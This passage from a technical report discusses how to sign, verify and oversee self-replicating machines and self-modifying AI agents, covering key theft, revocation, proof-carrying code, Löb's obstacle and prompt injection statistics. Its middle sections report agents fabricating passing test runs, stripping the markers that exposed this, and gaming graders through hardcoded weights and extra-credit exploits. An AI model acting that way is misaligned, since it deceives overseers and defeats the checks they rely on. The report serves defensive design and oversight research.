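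A thief with the design key can permanently take control of new machines away from the signer. The description includes the plans for the next verifier and its public key, so the thief can replace that key with their own and sign the altered description with the stolen one. The parent accepts it and builds an offspring that accepts only the thief's signatures. Revoking the stolen key may prevent more such offspring from being built, but it has no effect on those that already exist. To make this attack harder, the verifier can refuse any description that changes the public key unless it is also signed with a second key kept offline.

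### Blocking a return to old versions

As in the BlackLotus case, an old version with a known flaw stays validly signed. Designers can stop machines from returning to it with a counter that only goes up. Each signed description contains a version number v, and the machine stores the lowest version it will accept, m. The verifier requires a valid signature and

v ≥ m.

When a machine moves to version 2, it raises m to 2. It can store m in a row of tiny fuses, burning one each time m rises, and software cannot restore a burned fuse.

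An offspring's fuses are new and intact. If its counter starts at zero, it will accept every version the signer has ever approved. The signed description should therefore include the starting value of m, and the parent should build that value into the offspring's read-only memory. The counter still can't stop a machine that never receives version 2 from building flawed copies, because its m stays at 1.

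If the new version turns out to be worse than the old one, the counter still prevents a return to version 1, but the signer can approve the old design again as version 3.

### How many copies a delay allows

If N machines with a flawed design double in number every T days, and revocation takes D days, the number of new copies is

N × (2^(D/T) − 1).

The table starts with 1,000 machines and uses three revocation delays from the Stuxnet case. Verisign revoked JMicron's certificate 5 days after its misuse came to light. It revoked Realtek's certificate 172 days after the attackers used it and 29 days after the first report of the worm.

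| Doubling time | Copies in 5 days | Copies in 29 days | Copies in 172 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 10 | 57 | 390 |
| 30 days | 120 | 950 | 52,000 |
| 7 days | 640 | 17,000 | 2.5 × 10¹⁰ |
| 1 day | 31,000 | 5.4 × 10¹¹ | 6 × 10⁵⁴ |

The last figure is physically impossible because the machines would run out of material long before reaching it. At the slower doubling times, most of the damage comes from the months before anybody notices the misuse, so delivering the list faster would achieve little without faster detection.

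The formula also implies that if the signer can tolerate at most tenfold growth, revocation has to take effect within log₂ 10, or about 3.3, doubling times. With a delay of 172 days, the doubling time must be at least 52 days. A designer who cannot shorten the delay can slow the copying instead.

### Approvals that expire

The alternative is to approve a design for a limited period and renew the approval while all is well. Researchers in AI governance have proposed this for the chips that train large AI models, under the name offline licensing. In a typical version:

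1. The chip contains a regulator's public key and has its own identity number.
2. The regulator signs a licence that names the chip and permits a certain amount of computation.
3. The owner delivers the licence to the chip by any convenient route, so the chip needs no network connection.
4. The chip checks the signature, makes sure that it has not used this licence before, and starts counting.
5. When the permitted amount runs out, the chip stops or slows down until it gets another licence.

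Expiry turns the problem of silence around, because the signer can stop a machine by doing nothing.

| | Revocation | Expiring approval |
|---|---|---|
| If messages do not arrive | The machine usually continues | The machine stops when its approval ends |
| Longest delay after the signer decides to stop | No limit | One approval period |
| Work for the signer | Only when something goes wrong | Regular renewals |
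| If the signer disappears | The machines continue without supervision | All the machines stop |
| How an attacker might defeat it | Block the list | Steal the renewal key or interfere with the clock or counter |

If the population may grow at most tenfold before an approval expires, the approval can last no longer than 3.3 doubling times. That is about 100 days if the population doubles every month, but only 55 minutes if it doubles every 1,000 seconds.

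The chip proposals do not transfer directly to replicators, because chips are made in factories and do not copy themselves. A parent can copy its licence into every offspring unless the licence names a particular machine. If licences name machines, every new machine needs its own, and the signer faces the same workload as the outsider who had to certify 190 million offspring per second. Each machine also needs an identity that its relatives cannot copy.

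It takes less work to renew approval of the design for all machines at once, for example with a signed message that permits them to build it until 1 March. They can all use the same message, and copying it does no harm. But each machine then needs a clock that nobody can set back, and its parent builds that clock. The designer could have a trusted factory supply the clocks, or make the approval depend on a broadcast that arrives at every copying cycle.

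Expiring approvals are the better choice for machines that replicate quickly and whose interruption would only be inconvenient. Machines that run a hospital or keep people alive in a lunar base should not shut down because someone jammed the signal renewing their approval. They could stop reproducing when their approval expires but continue their other work.

### When machines outlive their certificates

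Microsoft issued the main Secure Boot certificates in 2011, and they have begun to expire. Their replacements date from 2023.

| 2011 certificate | What it approves | Expiry |
|---|---|---|
| Key exchange certificate | Changes to the allowed and forbidden lists | Late June 2026 |
| UEFI certificate | Start-up programs and drivers from other companies | 27 June 2026 |
| Windows Production certificate | The Windows boot loader | 19 October 2026 |

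The exact date for the key exchange certificate varies: Notebookcheck gives 24 June, while Eclypsium's *Microsoft Secure Boot certificates expire 2026* gives 27 June.

Microsoft's *When Secure Boot certificates expire on Windows devices* (2026) says that PCs without the new certificates still start and operate normally but no longer receive security updates for boot components. Eclypsium, which sells a tool for finding affected PCs, adds that they cannot receive new revocations either. These PCs therefore keep accepting old approved programs, even ones later found to be flawed, so this form of expiry gives none of the protection of an expiring licence.

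Refusing to start would have avoided that, but it would also have disabled every PC that missed the update. The designer of a long-lived replicator should arrange the change of keys before the first machine leaves the factory. The read-only memory can hold two or three successor public keys, with the matching private keys kept offline until the signer needs them. Alternatively, the signer can approve a description containing the new key by signing it with the old key and adding the second signature recommended above. Offspring built from that description start with the new key, but older machines still depend on the old one, so the signer has to guard it until the last of them has stopped.

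### Signatures that resist quantum computers

Most signatures today use RSA or elliptic curves, and a large enough quantum computer could work out their private keys from the public ones. Nobody has built such a computer. If somebody does by 2050, a machine made today that still relies on an elliptic-curve key would be vulnerable to forged signatures, however carefully the signer has guarded the key.

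NIST published its first general-purpose standards for quantum-resistant signatures in August 2024. One of them, SLH-DSA, relies only on hash functions. A one-time signature invented by Leslie Lamport in the 1970s shows the basic idea:

1. The signer chooses 256 pairs of random numbers and keeps them secret.
2. The signer publishes the hashes of all 512 numbers as the public key.
3. To sign a description, the signer computes its 256-bit hash. For each bit, they reveal one number from the matching pair, the left one for a 0 and the right one for a 1.
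4. The verifier hashes the revealed numbers and compares the results with the public key.

A forger would have to reverse the hash to find numbers that the signer has not revealed. Each key can safely sign only one text, because a second signature would reveal more of the numbers. Modern schemes use hash trees to combine many such keys.

The main drawback is signature size. An elliptic-curve signature takes 64 bytes, the smallest SLH-DSA signature takes 7,856, and ML-DSA, a faster scheme from the same set of standards, needs at least 2,420. Even the largest of these adds little to a 125-megabyte description. SLH-DSA is also slow to sign, but this matters little if the signer approves only a few designs a year. It relies only on hash functions, which makes it a good choice for a verifier that nobody can update.

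Some older hash-based schemes, such as LMS, require the signer to record which one-time keys they have already used. If a signer restores an old backup and uses one of those keys again, an attacker may be able to forge a signature. SLH-DSA avoids this danger, so it is safer to use with backups.

A cautious designer can require both an elliptic-curve signature and a quantum-resistant one, so that a forger has to break both schemes. Accepting either one alone would be a mistake, because the forger would only have to break the weaker scheme. The makers of the Flame malware could attack a weaker scheme because Windows still accepted signatures that used older hashes, even though Microsoft, as Fillinger and Stevens note, had been moving its new signatures to stronger hashes since at least 2008.

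## Approving changes that a machine makes to itself

A signature check that accepts only one fixed design rejects all self-modification, including improvements. If a machine is meant to rewrite its own code, an approver has to approve each new version before it is signed. This could be a person who reads the change, a program that tests the new version, or a program that checks a mathematical proof about it.

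| Signer | What approval shows | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | Somebody read the change and saw nothing wrong | People are slow and can miss a well-hidden flaw |
| Automatic tests | The new version did well on particular tasks | It may do badly on other tasks, or may have fooled the tests |
| Proof | The new version has a precisely stated property, under stated assumptions | Many of the properties that matter are hard to state, let alone prove |

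### Proofs attached to code

In 1997 the computer scientist George Necula published proof-carrying code, a way for a computer to run a stranger's program without trusting the stranger:

1. The computer's owner publishes a safety policy, such as "the program writes only to its own memory".
2. Whoever supplies the program also supplies a proof that it obeys the policy.
3. The computer works out from the program itself which logical statement has to be true for the program to obey the policy.
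4. A small checker goes through the proof and confirms that it proves this statement. Only then does the program run.

Checking a proof is mechanical, even when finding it takes ingenuity. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes the method as moving trust from the producer of the code to the checker.

Proof-carrying code needs no private key, so an attacker has none to steal. A signature check fails if a single byte of the program changes, but a proof check fails only if the proof no longer shows that the program obeys the policy. If an attacker edits the program and the proof still passes, the edited program obeys the policy too. A machine could therefore make any change to itself that it could prove safe, without waiting for a signer.

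The guarantee covers only what the policy states. A policy such as "the program never writes to the verifier's memory" is precise enough to prove, but "the next machine will do no harm" is not. The checker also becomes a root of trust and needs the same protection as any other verifier.

### The Gödel machine

Jürgen Schmidhuber wanted proofs to show that a change was an improvement as well as safe. His Gödel machine, which he first described in 2003, rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will help. *The New AI* explains how it works:

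1. The machine runs an ordinary program for its task and, alongside it, a proof searcher.
2. The searcher starts from axioms about the machine's hardware, its environment and its initial software, which includes the axioms themselves. The axioms also define a utility function, usually the reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life.
3. The searcher tries out small programs that can read the machine's entire state. Each can write a proof and a replacement program, called switchprog, into a reserved area of memory.
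4. The machine runs switchprog if the searcher proves that

E[utility if it switches now] > E[utility if it keeps searching],

where E means the expected value. The right-hand side includes the chance of finding a better replacement later.

Switchprog can replace any of the machine's software. *Goedel Machines* points out that this includes the proof searcher, which approves changes. If the utility function is wrong, the machine will make provable progress towards the wrong goal.

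Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) say in *Darwin Gödel Machine* that proving most changes beneficial is impossible in practice. For example, even a tool for running tests, which seems certain to help a coding agent, can confuse the agent if the tool was tuned for a different setup. Whether it helps depends on how the underlying language model was trained, and nobody has axioms that describe that.

### Why a machine struggles to approve its equal

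A Gödel machine that replaces its proof searcher has to trust the new one. Even if it keeps the old searcher, it has to trust proofs that the searcher has not found yet. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this difficulty in 2013 as the Löbian obstacle. In their setting, summarised in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), an agent acts only if it can prove that the action achieves a goal g. One possible action is to build a successor that follows the same rule.

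Suppose the agent reasons in a formal system T, a set of axioms and rules strong enough for arithmetic. Write □X for "T can prove X". The successor also uses T, so it takes an action only if □S, where S is the statement that this action achieves g. To approve the successor, the first agent has to get from "the successor has proved S" to "S is true". It needs

□S → S

for every action that the successor might take. This looks obvious to anyone who trusts T, but T usually cannot prove it. Löb's theorem, which *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) states in this form, says:

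if T proves □X → X, then T proves X.

By Löb's theorem, T can prove "if X is provable in T, then X is true" (□X → X) only when it can already prove X. If T could prove this for every X, that would include 0 = 1, so T would prove 0 = 1 and be inconsistent. The first agent would therefore have to prove in advance that every action open to the successor achieves the goal, and it would then have little need for a successor.

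The proof of the theorem relies on self-reference, like a program that prints its own text. Assume that T proves □X → X, and construct a sentence L for which T proves

L ↔ (□L → X).

1. Suppose that L is provable. Then □L → X is provable as well, because L is equivalent to it. T can also confirm that a proof of L exists, so □L is provable. Together these make X provable. T can carry out this argument itself, so T proves □L → □X.
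2. T also proves □X → X, by assumption. Combining the two gives □L → X.
3. But □L → X is equivalent to L, so T has now proved L.
4. Since T has a proof of L, it can prove □L. Together with step 2, this gives X.

*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) explains that the first agent has difficulty because it must accept every judgement its successor might make. Approving one particular judgement is much easier, because the agent can check the proof behind it.

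### Ways round the obstacle

One solution is to give each successor a weaker system. If T₁ consists of T₀ plus the axiom that everything T₀ proves is true, an agent that uses T₁ can approve a successor that uses T₀. Repeating the construction gives T₂, T₃ and so on. An agent that starts with T₁₀ can have ten generations of descendants, but the last one uses T₀ and cannot approve a successor in this way. This resembles Ellery's shrinking tail of memory cells, except that each generation also loses some of its ability to reason.

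Another solution is to restrict what the successor may do. *Paradoxes of rational agency* suggests letting the successor look for proofs but not act on them, so that the first agent can check each proof before acting. For a machine that edits itself, this could mean restricting which parts of its code it may rewrite.

Others have tried to avoid Löb's theorem by changing the logic. The theorem depends on a few assumptions about provability, so a system that lacks one of them may escape it. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when they include sentences about themselves, and proposes two that avoid the problem. *Paradoxes of rational agency* extends ordinary arithmetic with extra symbols for a similar purpose. With either approach, a designer would still have to build a useful agent on the new logic.

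The obstacle matters much less if the signer is outside the machine. A person can decide to trust a proof checker without proving within the checker's own logic that it is sound. If every generation must submit its changes to that same checker, no machine has to guarantee that its successor will judge changes correctly. However, the machine can then never improve the checker.

### Four systems that edit themselves

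The builders of current systems mostly no longer try to prove that a change is beneficial. All four systems below use a language model inside a harness, the software that gives the model its instructions and tools and carries out its actions. Each freezes some parts and lets the agent change others.

| System | Frozen | May change | Who approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) | The language model and the process that selects which agents to build on | The agent's code, including its tools and workflow | Automatic tests |
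| Ouroboros (August 2026) | The launcher, spending limit, emergency stop and core principles | Tools, prompts, memory and most of the harness | A panel of language models |
| Infinity Machine (October 2026) | Graders, hidden test data, budget and approval rules | Prompts, tools, stored lessons and the procedure for proposing changes | Automatic tests, with a person reviewing very large gains |
| L3M (September 2026) | The record of each agent's permissions and the harness that enforces them | The agent's own tools, its rules for handling events and its copy of its instructions | A type checker for new tools; other models or people for risky actions |

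Some builders let the agent change more of itself. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Hyperagents and a system called Gödel Agent also let the agent edit the procedure it uses to modify itself.

### Tests that an agent can fool

The Darwin Gödel Machine is one of the systems that Roesner and Kohno attacked with poisoned benchmarks. It keeps every new version of itself that runs and is still able to edit code. After 80 rounds, the best version solved 50% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a set of real programming problems, up from 20%.

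In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues used the system to reduce false reports. When its input was very long, the language model sometimes made up a test run in which every test passed, without running anything. The researchers detected this by using markers that the harness added to real tool calls. One agent removed the markers, which defeated the detector without stopping the false reports. This was possible because the grader depended on something that the agent could edit. A designer who freezes a grader therefore also needs to freeze whatever produces its evidence.

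*Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a system that follows that rule more strictly. The system has a fixed kernel, which does all the grading, and an editable "genome" of prompts, tools and stored lessons. The kernel records tool calls itself instead of relying on the agent's report, and it rejects any proposed edit that changes a kernel file by even one byte.

The agents still fooled the graders four times, usually within a single round. In one task, they had to build the smallest possible neural network that could add ten-digit numbers. An agent reduced the parameter count to one in 2.5 minutes by rewriting four of the network's weights as constants in the program. In a search for planets passing in front of stars, the grader gave extra credit for events seen only once or twice, and an agent submitted 279 of them.

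Ganesan acknowledges that two graders remained exploitable for a full round before he fixed them. Because graders are part of the kernel, the agents could neither weaken nor correct them, so the mistakes remained until a person noticed. In two of the four cases, an agent had described the trick in its notes before Ganesan found it in the scores. Reading those notes is an easy extra check, but it works only while agents are open about what they do.

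In later runs, agents also wrote the graders. The kernel tested each grader on known cases, another agent tried to cheat it, and a third agent checked the final answer without seeing the grader. In a search for small sorting networks, one grader ranked networks in reverse order. A network with 179 comparisons would have beaten the record of 180 but received a worse score. All the checks passed because they tested whether the grader accepted valid answers, not whether it ranked them correctly. The search only matched the record, so the error did no damage.

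### When small losses add up

An edit to the Infinity Machine's genome also has to pass a comparison with the current version. The kernel runs both versions on two sets of tasks, one of which the agent does not use when proposing the edit. The edit fails if the score on either set drops by more than 0.03 or if the new version costs more than 1.5 times as much to run. If the score rises by more than 0.3, a person has to review the edit, since such a large gain may be a sign of cheating.

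Only one edit that the system derived from its own experience has gone through this comparison. It added four lessons from earlier runs, such as not repeating failed searches. The score rose from 0.927 to 0.944 on one set and stayed at 1.000 on the other, but the cost doubled, so the kernel rejected the edit. All of the system's discoveries therefore came from the original genome. One edit is too little evidence to tell whether this approval process allows useful improvement.

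The comparison is between each new version and the one before it, so small losses can accumulate over many edits. If ten edits in a row each lower the score by 0.03 and raise the cost by half, all ten pass, but the score has fallen by 0.3 and the cost has risen about 58-fold. The signer should therefore also compare every version with a fixed original. The same applies to safety tests, where a slight loss in each version may look like noise.

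### Language models as reviewers

*Ouroboros* (Razzhigaev, Gritsaev and colleagues, 2026) describes a copy of the Ouroboros system called Hope, which ran for 161 days up to 6 August 2026 and talked to about 3,600 people. People could suggest changes, but Hope decided which ones to pursue.

A change to Hope's code goes through four steps:

1. The system runs simple automatic checks and computes a fingerprint of the proposed change.
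2. A panel of language models reviews the change against a written constitution, which the agent cannot delete or replace.
3. If too few reviewers respond, the change cannot pass.
4. The system computes the fingerprint again and abandons the change if it differs. This closes the gap between the check and the use.

The owner can also switch on a reviewer that considers the entire code base, or leave it off to save on model use.

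A panel reviewed 1,522 of Hope's attempts to edit itself and blocked 63.5% of those in the most recent period. This shows that the panel doesn't simply approve every change, but it doesn't show how many bad changes the panel missed. If one attempt in 20 had contained a serious flaw and the panel had missed a tenth of those, about eight flawed changes would have got through.

Razzhigaev and colleagues warn that the reviewers can share blind spots with the agent. Adding more reviewers with the same blind spots helps little. An agent may also get a flawed change approved by resubmitting it. If a panel misses a particular flaw 10% of the time, and its verdicts vary independently, an agent that submits the same change ten times has a 65% chance of getting it approved. A signer should therefore keep a record of rejected changes and treat resubmissions with suspicion.

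Hope also changed what its reviewers see. Some reviews of its own code were failing because the material was too long for the reviewing model. Hope traced the fault and wrote a replacement that selects files by how many connections they have to the rest of the program, and the panel approved it. The repair was sensible, but reviewers may now be less likely to see a flaw in a poorly connected file. The code that selects evidence for reviewers should therefore be among the frozen parts.

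In the most alarming incident that Razzhigaev and colleagues report, nearly all of a set of files that Hope had not yet committed were deleted, and an existing rescue mechanism responded. They recorded no case in which Hope resisted a shutdown. A supervising program receives the stop command before Hope can handle it, so stopping does not depend on Hope's cooperation.

### Tools that declare what they can do

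L3M comes closest to proof-carrying code. It is written in Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. An agent in L3M can write new tools for itself, and each tool must declare which kinds of access it uses. Suppose an agent writes a tool to count unfinished items in a set of files, and the tool declares only that it reads files. The type checker rejects the tool if its code tries to reach the network. Even if the tool also declares network access, it can use only the permissions the agent already has.

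Eisenach and colleagues have also proved some properties of the harness itself, including that an agent created by another agent cannot have more permissions than its parent. If an edit to the harness breaks one of these theorems, the program no longer compiles.

However, an agent that can edit the theorem can get around this by weakening the statement or adding a convenient assumption so that the program compiles again. Eisenach and colleagues therefore want someone other than the agent to hold the specification. In a system that uses proof, the signature should cover each theorem's statement and assumptions. The proofs can change freely because the checker will reject a bad one.

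The theorems cover individual checks, and nobody has proved that the checks together make the whole system safe. The theorems also do not show that an agent uses its permissions well or, as Eisenach and colleagues note, that a patch is correct.

The restrictions reduce how much work an agent can do. In a test on 37 programming tasks with three attempts at each, L3M solved 27.0% when the agent had only tools whose effects the harness could undo or whose reach it had limited in advance. It solved 41.7% when the agent also had an ordinary command line. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, solved 59.5% with its permission checks off. Some of the gap between Claude Code and L3M with a command line is probably because nobody had yet tuned L3M for performance.

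### Can human reviewers keep up?

Hope made 1,085 changes to its own code in 161 days, about seven a day, and the code had grown to 175,755 lines. A reviewer who reads 300 lines an hour would need almost 15 working weeks to read it once. Reading only the changes is quicker, but the effect of a change often depends on code the reviewer has not read.

If an agent makes seven small changes to itself a day, one person could probably review them all. A thousand agents that each edit themselves at that rate would produce about 7,000 changes a day, and at ten minutes per change, reviewing them would take about 146 full-time reviewers. If all thousand agents run the same version, one review of each change covers them all. Human review is therefore a good reason to let only one copy develop changes and to give the others the approved result.

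People who receive too many requests may also get used to approving them and stop checking each one carefully. Eisenach and colleagues cite a finding that users approve about 93% of Claude Code's permission requests. This doesn't prove that users are careless, since most of the requests may be harmless.

L3M is designed to send people fewer approval requests. If an agent proposes a risky action, a second model reviews it and may suggest a safer way to do the same job. The two models can exchange arguments, and a person decides only if the models still disagree. When the second model reviewed every use of the command line in tests, only 2.4% of these actions would have needed a person's decision. The agent switched to a safer tool in about 6% of cases and withdrew the action in another 2%.

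Reviewing an action took about 2.6 extra calls to a language model and typically 8.6 seconds. The share of tasks solved hardly changed. But these were ordinary programming tasks, and nobody was trying to mislead the reviewer, so the results don't show how many dangerous actions review would catch.

When people can't review every change, a designer should reserve human review for changes to the verifier, the graders, the permissions and the review process itself. These changes should be rare, and a mistake in any of them affects every later approval.

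### Permissions when an agent copies itself

A signature remains valid for any number of copies, but permission to spend money or use equipment should not multiply with them. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives the example of an agent that may spend 100 units and run one process at a time. It produces two improved versions, and each passes every test. If both inherit its permissions, together they can spend 200 units and run two processes at a time. After ten rounds of doubling, 1,024 agents could spend 102,400 units, although no single approval was wrong.

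Copies can also combine their permissions. Suppose one copy keeps the right to read confidential files and the other keeps the right to send messages outside the organisation. Together they could leak the files, even if the signer would never have let one agent both read them and send them out.

Zhu and Wang keep the permissions in a ledger that the agents cannot edit. Every protected action, such as a payment, has to go through a broker that consults this ledger. When an agent forks, a single transaction cancels its permissions and activates those of its successors. The ledger enforces

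amount spent so far + total of all remaining allowances ≤ original grant.

If the agent has spent 30 of its 100 units, its two successors can share at most 70, for example 40 and 30. Some rights cannot be split, and only one successor can receive them.

Doing all this in one transaction also matters when an agent replaces itself with a single successor. If the system activates the new version before retiring the old one, a crash between the two steps leaves both with permission to act.

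A rollback restores an earlier version of the agent's code. Suppose the successor with 40 units spends 10, turns out to be faulty, and goes back to the original code. If the allowance were tied to the code, it would return to 100 units. In Zhu and Wang's system, the restored agent counts as a new generation, so it needs a new approval and gets at most the 30 units that its predecessor had left. Ouroboros does not require another review for a return to previously reviewed code. That is useful in an emergency, but somebody may have found a flaw in the old version since its review.

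The ledger also makes it easier to withdraw permission from an entire family of agents. Each agent's record lists all its ancestors, so if the signer cancels one of them, the broker refuses the next request from every descendant, including a copy that has been offline for months. The signer doesn't have to send a revocation list to every machine, because the machines have to contact the broker. This control would not stop an agent that can act without the broker, such as a replicator that builds copies from scrap.

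An agent must also not be able to approve its own changes through proxies. If it creates three reviewers and they all vote for its next version, they count as one reviewer under the agent's control. Zhu and Wang therefore require approval from someone whose authority does not come from the agent that proposed the change.

Their prototype made the expected decision in all 32 test cases, and they also tried it with a modified agent from the Darwin Gödel Machine. The prototype does not yet verify its callers or support public-key signatures, and a working system would need both. The proofs assume that every protected action goes through the broker.

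Conserving permissions limits the growth of machines that are meant to multiply, much as Ellery's counter does. A grant of 100 units can support at most 100 agents that need one unit each. Someone outside the population then has to decide whether to issue more.

### What signed code leaves out

Even if every change to an agent's code has a valid signature, the agent's behaviour can change in other ways.

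| What changes | How it can alter behaviour | Possible control |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | The language model may follow new instructions | Sign the prompts together with the code |
| Memory | Stored lessons influence later decisions | Log every entry and let an outsider restore an earlier state |
| Retrieved text | A web page or message can contain hidden instructions | Limit what the agent can do after reading it |
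| Learned weights | Further training can affect any of the agent's abilities | Hash the weights and approve each update |
| Choice of model | A different model may refuse less or have new abilities | Approve each model and version separately |

Short pieces of text can have large effects. The edit that doubled the Infinity Machine's running costs consisted of four written lessons and changed no program code.

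Prompts are easy to sign if they rarely change. L3M's developers let each agent edit its own copy of its instructions, but only a person can publish a new version for other agents to adopt. This prevents an agent from passing a harmful instruction to the others by publishing it.

Memory is harder to control because an agent adds to it constantly. By August, Hope had accumulated 227 megabytes of memory. If a person had to sign every entry, the agent could hardly learn from its work. Zhu and Wang's prototype records the hash of an agent's memory policy (the rules for how it uses its memory), along with its code, model choice and skills. This detects a change to the rules but not a false or malicious memory that complies with them.

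Nobody can sign retrieved text in advance, because the agent has not read it yet. Eisenach and colleagues assume that a hostile web page can take full control of the model that reads it, and try to limit the damage. In one arrangement, the main agent never sees the page, and a separate model with no permissions reads it and answers a single question with "yes", "no" or "unclear". The page can make that answer wrong, but it can pass on at most log₂ 3 (about 1.6) bits per question, provided that nothing else about the exchange, such as its timing, carries information.

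A change of model may be the easiest change to overlook. Razzhigaev and colleagues point out that an agent can switch to another provider's model through an ordinary settings change, and that this can alter what the agent can do and what it refuses to do. Ouroboros therefore treats such a switch as a change to audit. If the model runs on a provider's computers, the provider can also update it without changing anything on the agent's side. The signer can ask for a fixed version but has to trust the provider to supply it.

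The Darwin Gödel Machine cannot change its weights yet, but Zhang and colleagues hope that later versions will rewrite their own training programs. A hash can show that an agent is running the approved weights. But a reviewer who compares two sets of weights sees billions of slightly different numbers and cannot read the change like a change to code. For now, reviewers must rely mainly on tests to approve new weights, so an agent that trains itself could exploit the same weaknesses in graders that the coding agents found.

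## Judging what an approved design will do

A signature check uses only the text, the public key and the signature, so it can show that the text is exactly what the signer approved, but not how the machine will behave. Behaviour also depends on what the machine reads, where it is and what people ask of it, so any promise about behaviour rests on the signer's judgement. The signer may have misjudged the design, or the machine may later meet inputs that the signer never considered.

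### Why no program can recognise every virus

Fred Cohen showed in the 1980s that no automatic test can let a signer approve every harmless program and reject every harmful one, even when viruses are the only harm considered. *Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1987) defines a virus as a program that can modify other programs to include a copy of itself, possibly an altered one.

Assume that someone has a perfect detector D, which always answers correctly whether a program is a virus. An attacker can then write a program CV that runs D on CV's own text:

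if D(CV) = "not a virus", infect another program; otherwise, do nothing.

If D returns "virus", CV infects nothing, so it is not a virus. If D returns "not a virus", CV infects another program, so it is one. D is wrong in both cases, so no perfect detector can exist.

Banning programs that contain the detector would not help, because the same result can be proved without them. In *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, Evans derives it from Alan Turing's proof that no program can tell, for every program, whether it eventually stops. Evans takes any program P, makes it write only to temporary copies of files so that it cannot infect anything, and adds a routine at the end that infects a real file. The combined program is a virus if and only if P stops, so a perfect virus detector could tell whether any program stops, which Turing proved impossible.

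Rice's theorem extends the result to any property of what programs do that some programs have and others lack. No program can decide correctly in every case whether a given program has such a property.

Cohen also shows that a signer reviewing self-modifications cannot rely on the easier rule of approving any new version that behaves exactly like the old one, because no detector can always tell whether two programs are equivalent. Suppose two versions of a program are identical except for one line, and each runs the detector to check whether the two are equivalent. If the detector returns yes, one version prints 1 and the other prints 0, so the detector is wrong. If it returns no, neither prints anything, so the detector is wrong because they behave identically.

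Watching what a program does is no more reliable in general. Cohen points out that a compiler that compiles a new version of itself is a virus by his definition, although this is a normal use of a compiler. Copying is also a replicator's normal function, so an observer cannot tell from copying alone whether the machine is harmful.

### Refusing what the signer cannot analyse

These proofs apply to a test that must answer correctly about every possible program, but a signer can refuse to answer. Evans notes that a detector that flags every program as a virus never misses one. That detector is useless, but there are more practical rules between it and a perfect detector, which is impossible.

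| Signer's rule | Harmful designs that pass | Harmless designs that fail |
|---|---|---|
| Approve everything | All | None |
| Approve unless the design resembles something known to be harmful | Mostly new ones | Those that look similar by chance |
| Approve only if an analysis shows that the design is harmless | None, if the analysis and its assumptions are correct | Those that the analysis cannot handle |
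| Refuse everything | None | All |

Under the third rule, undecidability limits how many kinds of design the signer can handle, but it doesn't stop them from proving that a particular design has a stated property. The previous section's difficulty with proofs about successors also comes from generality, since it disappears when the signer can check each judgement separately.

The rule also encourages engineers to submit designs that are easy to analyse. If a construction program is a fixed list of a million steps with no loops or conditions, it will certainly stop, and the signer can simulate all of it. Cohen makes the related point that viruses need a system that interprets information in a general way, so a system that can only display files cannot be infected. A constructor that can only put listed parts in listed places is limited in a similar way. But if the finished offspring contains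 a general-purpose computer, the signer also has to judge that computer's software, which is much harder.

Real computers have finite memory, so in theory running a program until it finishes or repeats an earlier state would show whether it stops. Evans explains that this is hopeless in practice because even 16 kilobytes of memory can be in 2¹³¹⁰⁷² different states, a number with more than 39,000 digits.

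Restricting a program is more useful than trying to predict what it will do. Evans observes that the impossibility proofs do not rule out changing a suspicious program before running it, for example by redirecting everything it writes to temporary files. The gate at the motor described earlier works this way, so the signer doesn't need to know which commands the controller will send. Someone still has to define the forbidden actions precisely enough to stop the harmful ones without stopping useful work.

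### Approved code that does something else

Even a careful analysis of a program can fail if an attacker controls what the program reads. Cohen argued that data and programs are not fundamentally different, because information has meaning only when something interprets it.

Shacham (2007), in *The Geometry of Innocent Flesh on the Bone*, showed that an attacker can perform arbitrary computation on the x86 processors used in most PCs without adding new code. The attacker needs a bug that lets them choose which instruction runs next. They can then jump between short sequences of instructions already in memory, which Shacham called gadgets. Arbitrary computation is possible if memory contains enough of these gadgets.

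A later journal version, *Return-Oriented Programming*, extends the technique to SPARC, a very different kind of processor. It also shows that the technique works on systems that block the execution of anything newly written to memory. A verifier could hash the program's code before, during and after such an attack and get the right value each time, because the attacker changes only data, specifically the addresses that determine where the processor continues.

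This attack needs a bug in the approved program. Many newer processors make it harder by checking that a jump goes to a permitted place.

Prompt injection doesn't need a bug of that kind. A language model receives its instructions and the material it is working on as text, and has no reliable way to keep the two apart. An attacker can therefore put instructions into a web page, email or file that the model will read, and the program, weights and original prompt will still match their signatures.

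Measured attack success rates vary widely. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 models. About 3% of the attempts succeeded. Every model was vulnerable, with rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In *INFUSE* (2026), an October benchmark that includes several older models, an average of 19.6% of attacks succeeded as scored by a language model, and 15.4% under a stricter automatic rule.

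Some newer models do better when attackers can try repeatedly. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) gives these results from one benchmark:

| Model | Attacks that succeeded within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% |
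| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% |

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) reported that the model performed similarly to or better than Opus 5 on every prompt injection test in the card. In Anthropic's agent tests, which left out the extra safeguards used in its products, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model tested. A model can therefore get better at ignoring hidden instructions from strangers without getting better at refusing harmful requests from its user.

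The ranking also depends on the test. Sol was the most robust of the three GPT-5.6 models in the table, but the least robust in OpenAI's own tests of attacks hidden in outside content. Those attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). A signer should therefore test an agent with the tools and kinds of text it will handle in use.

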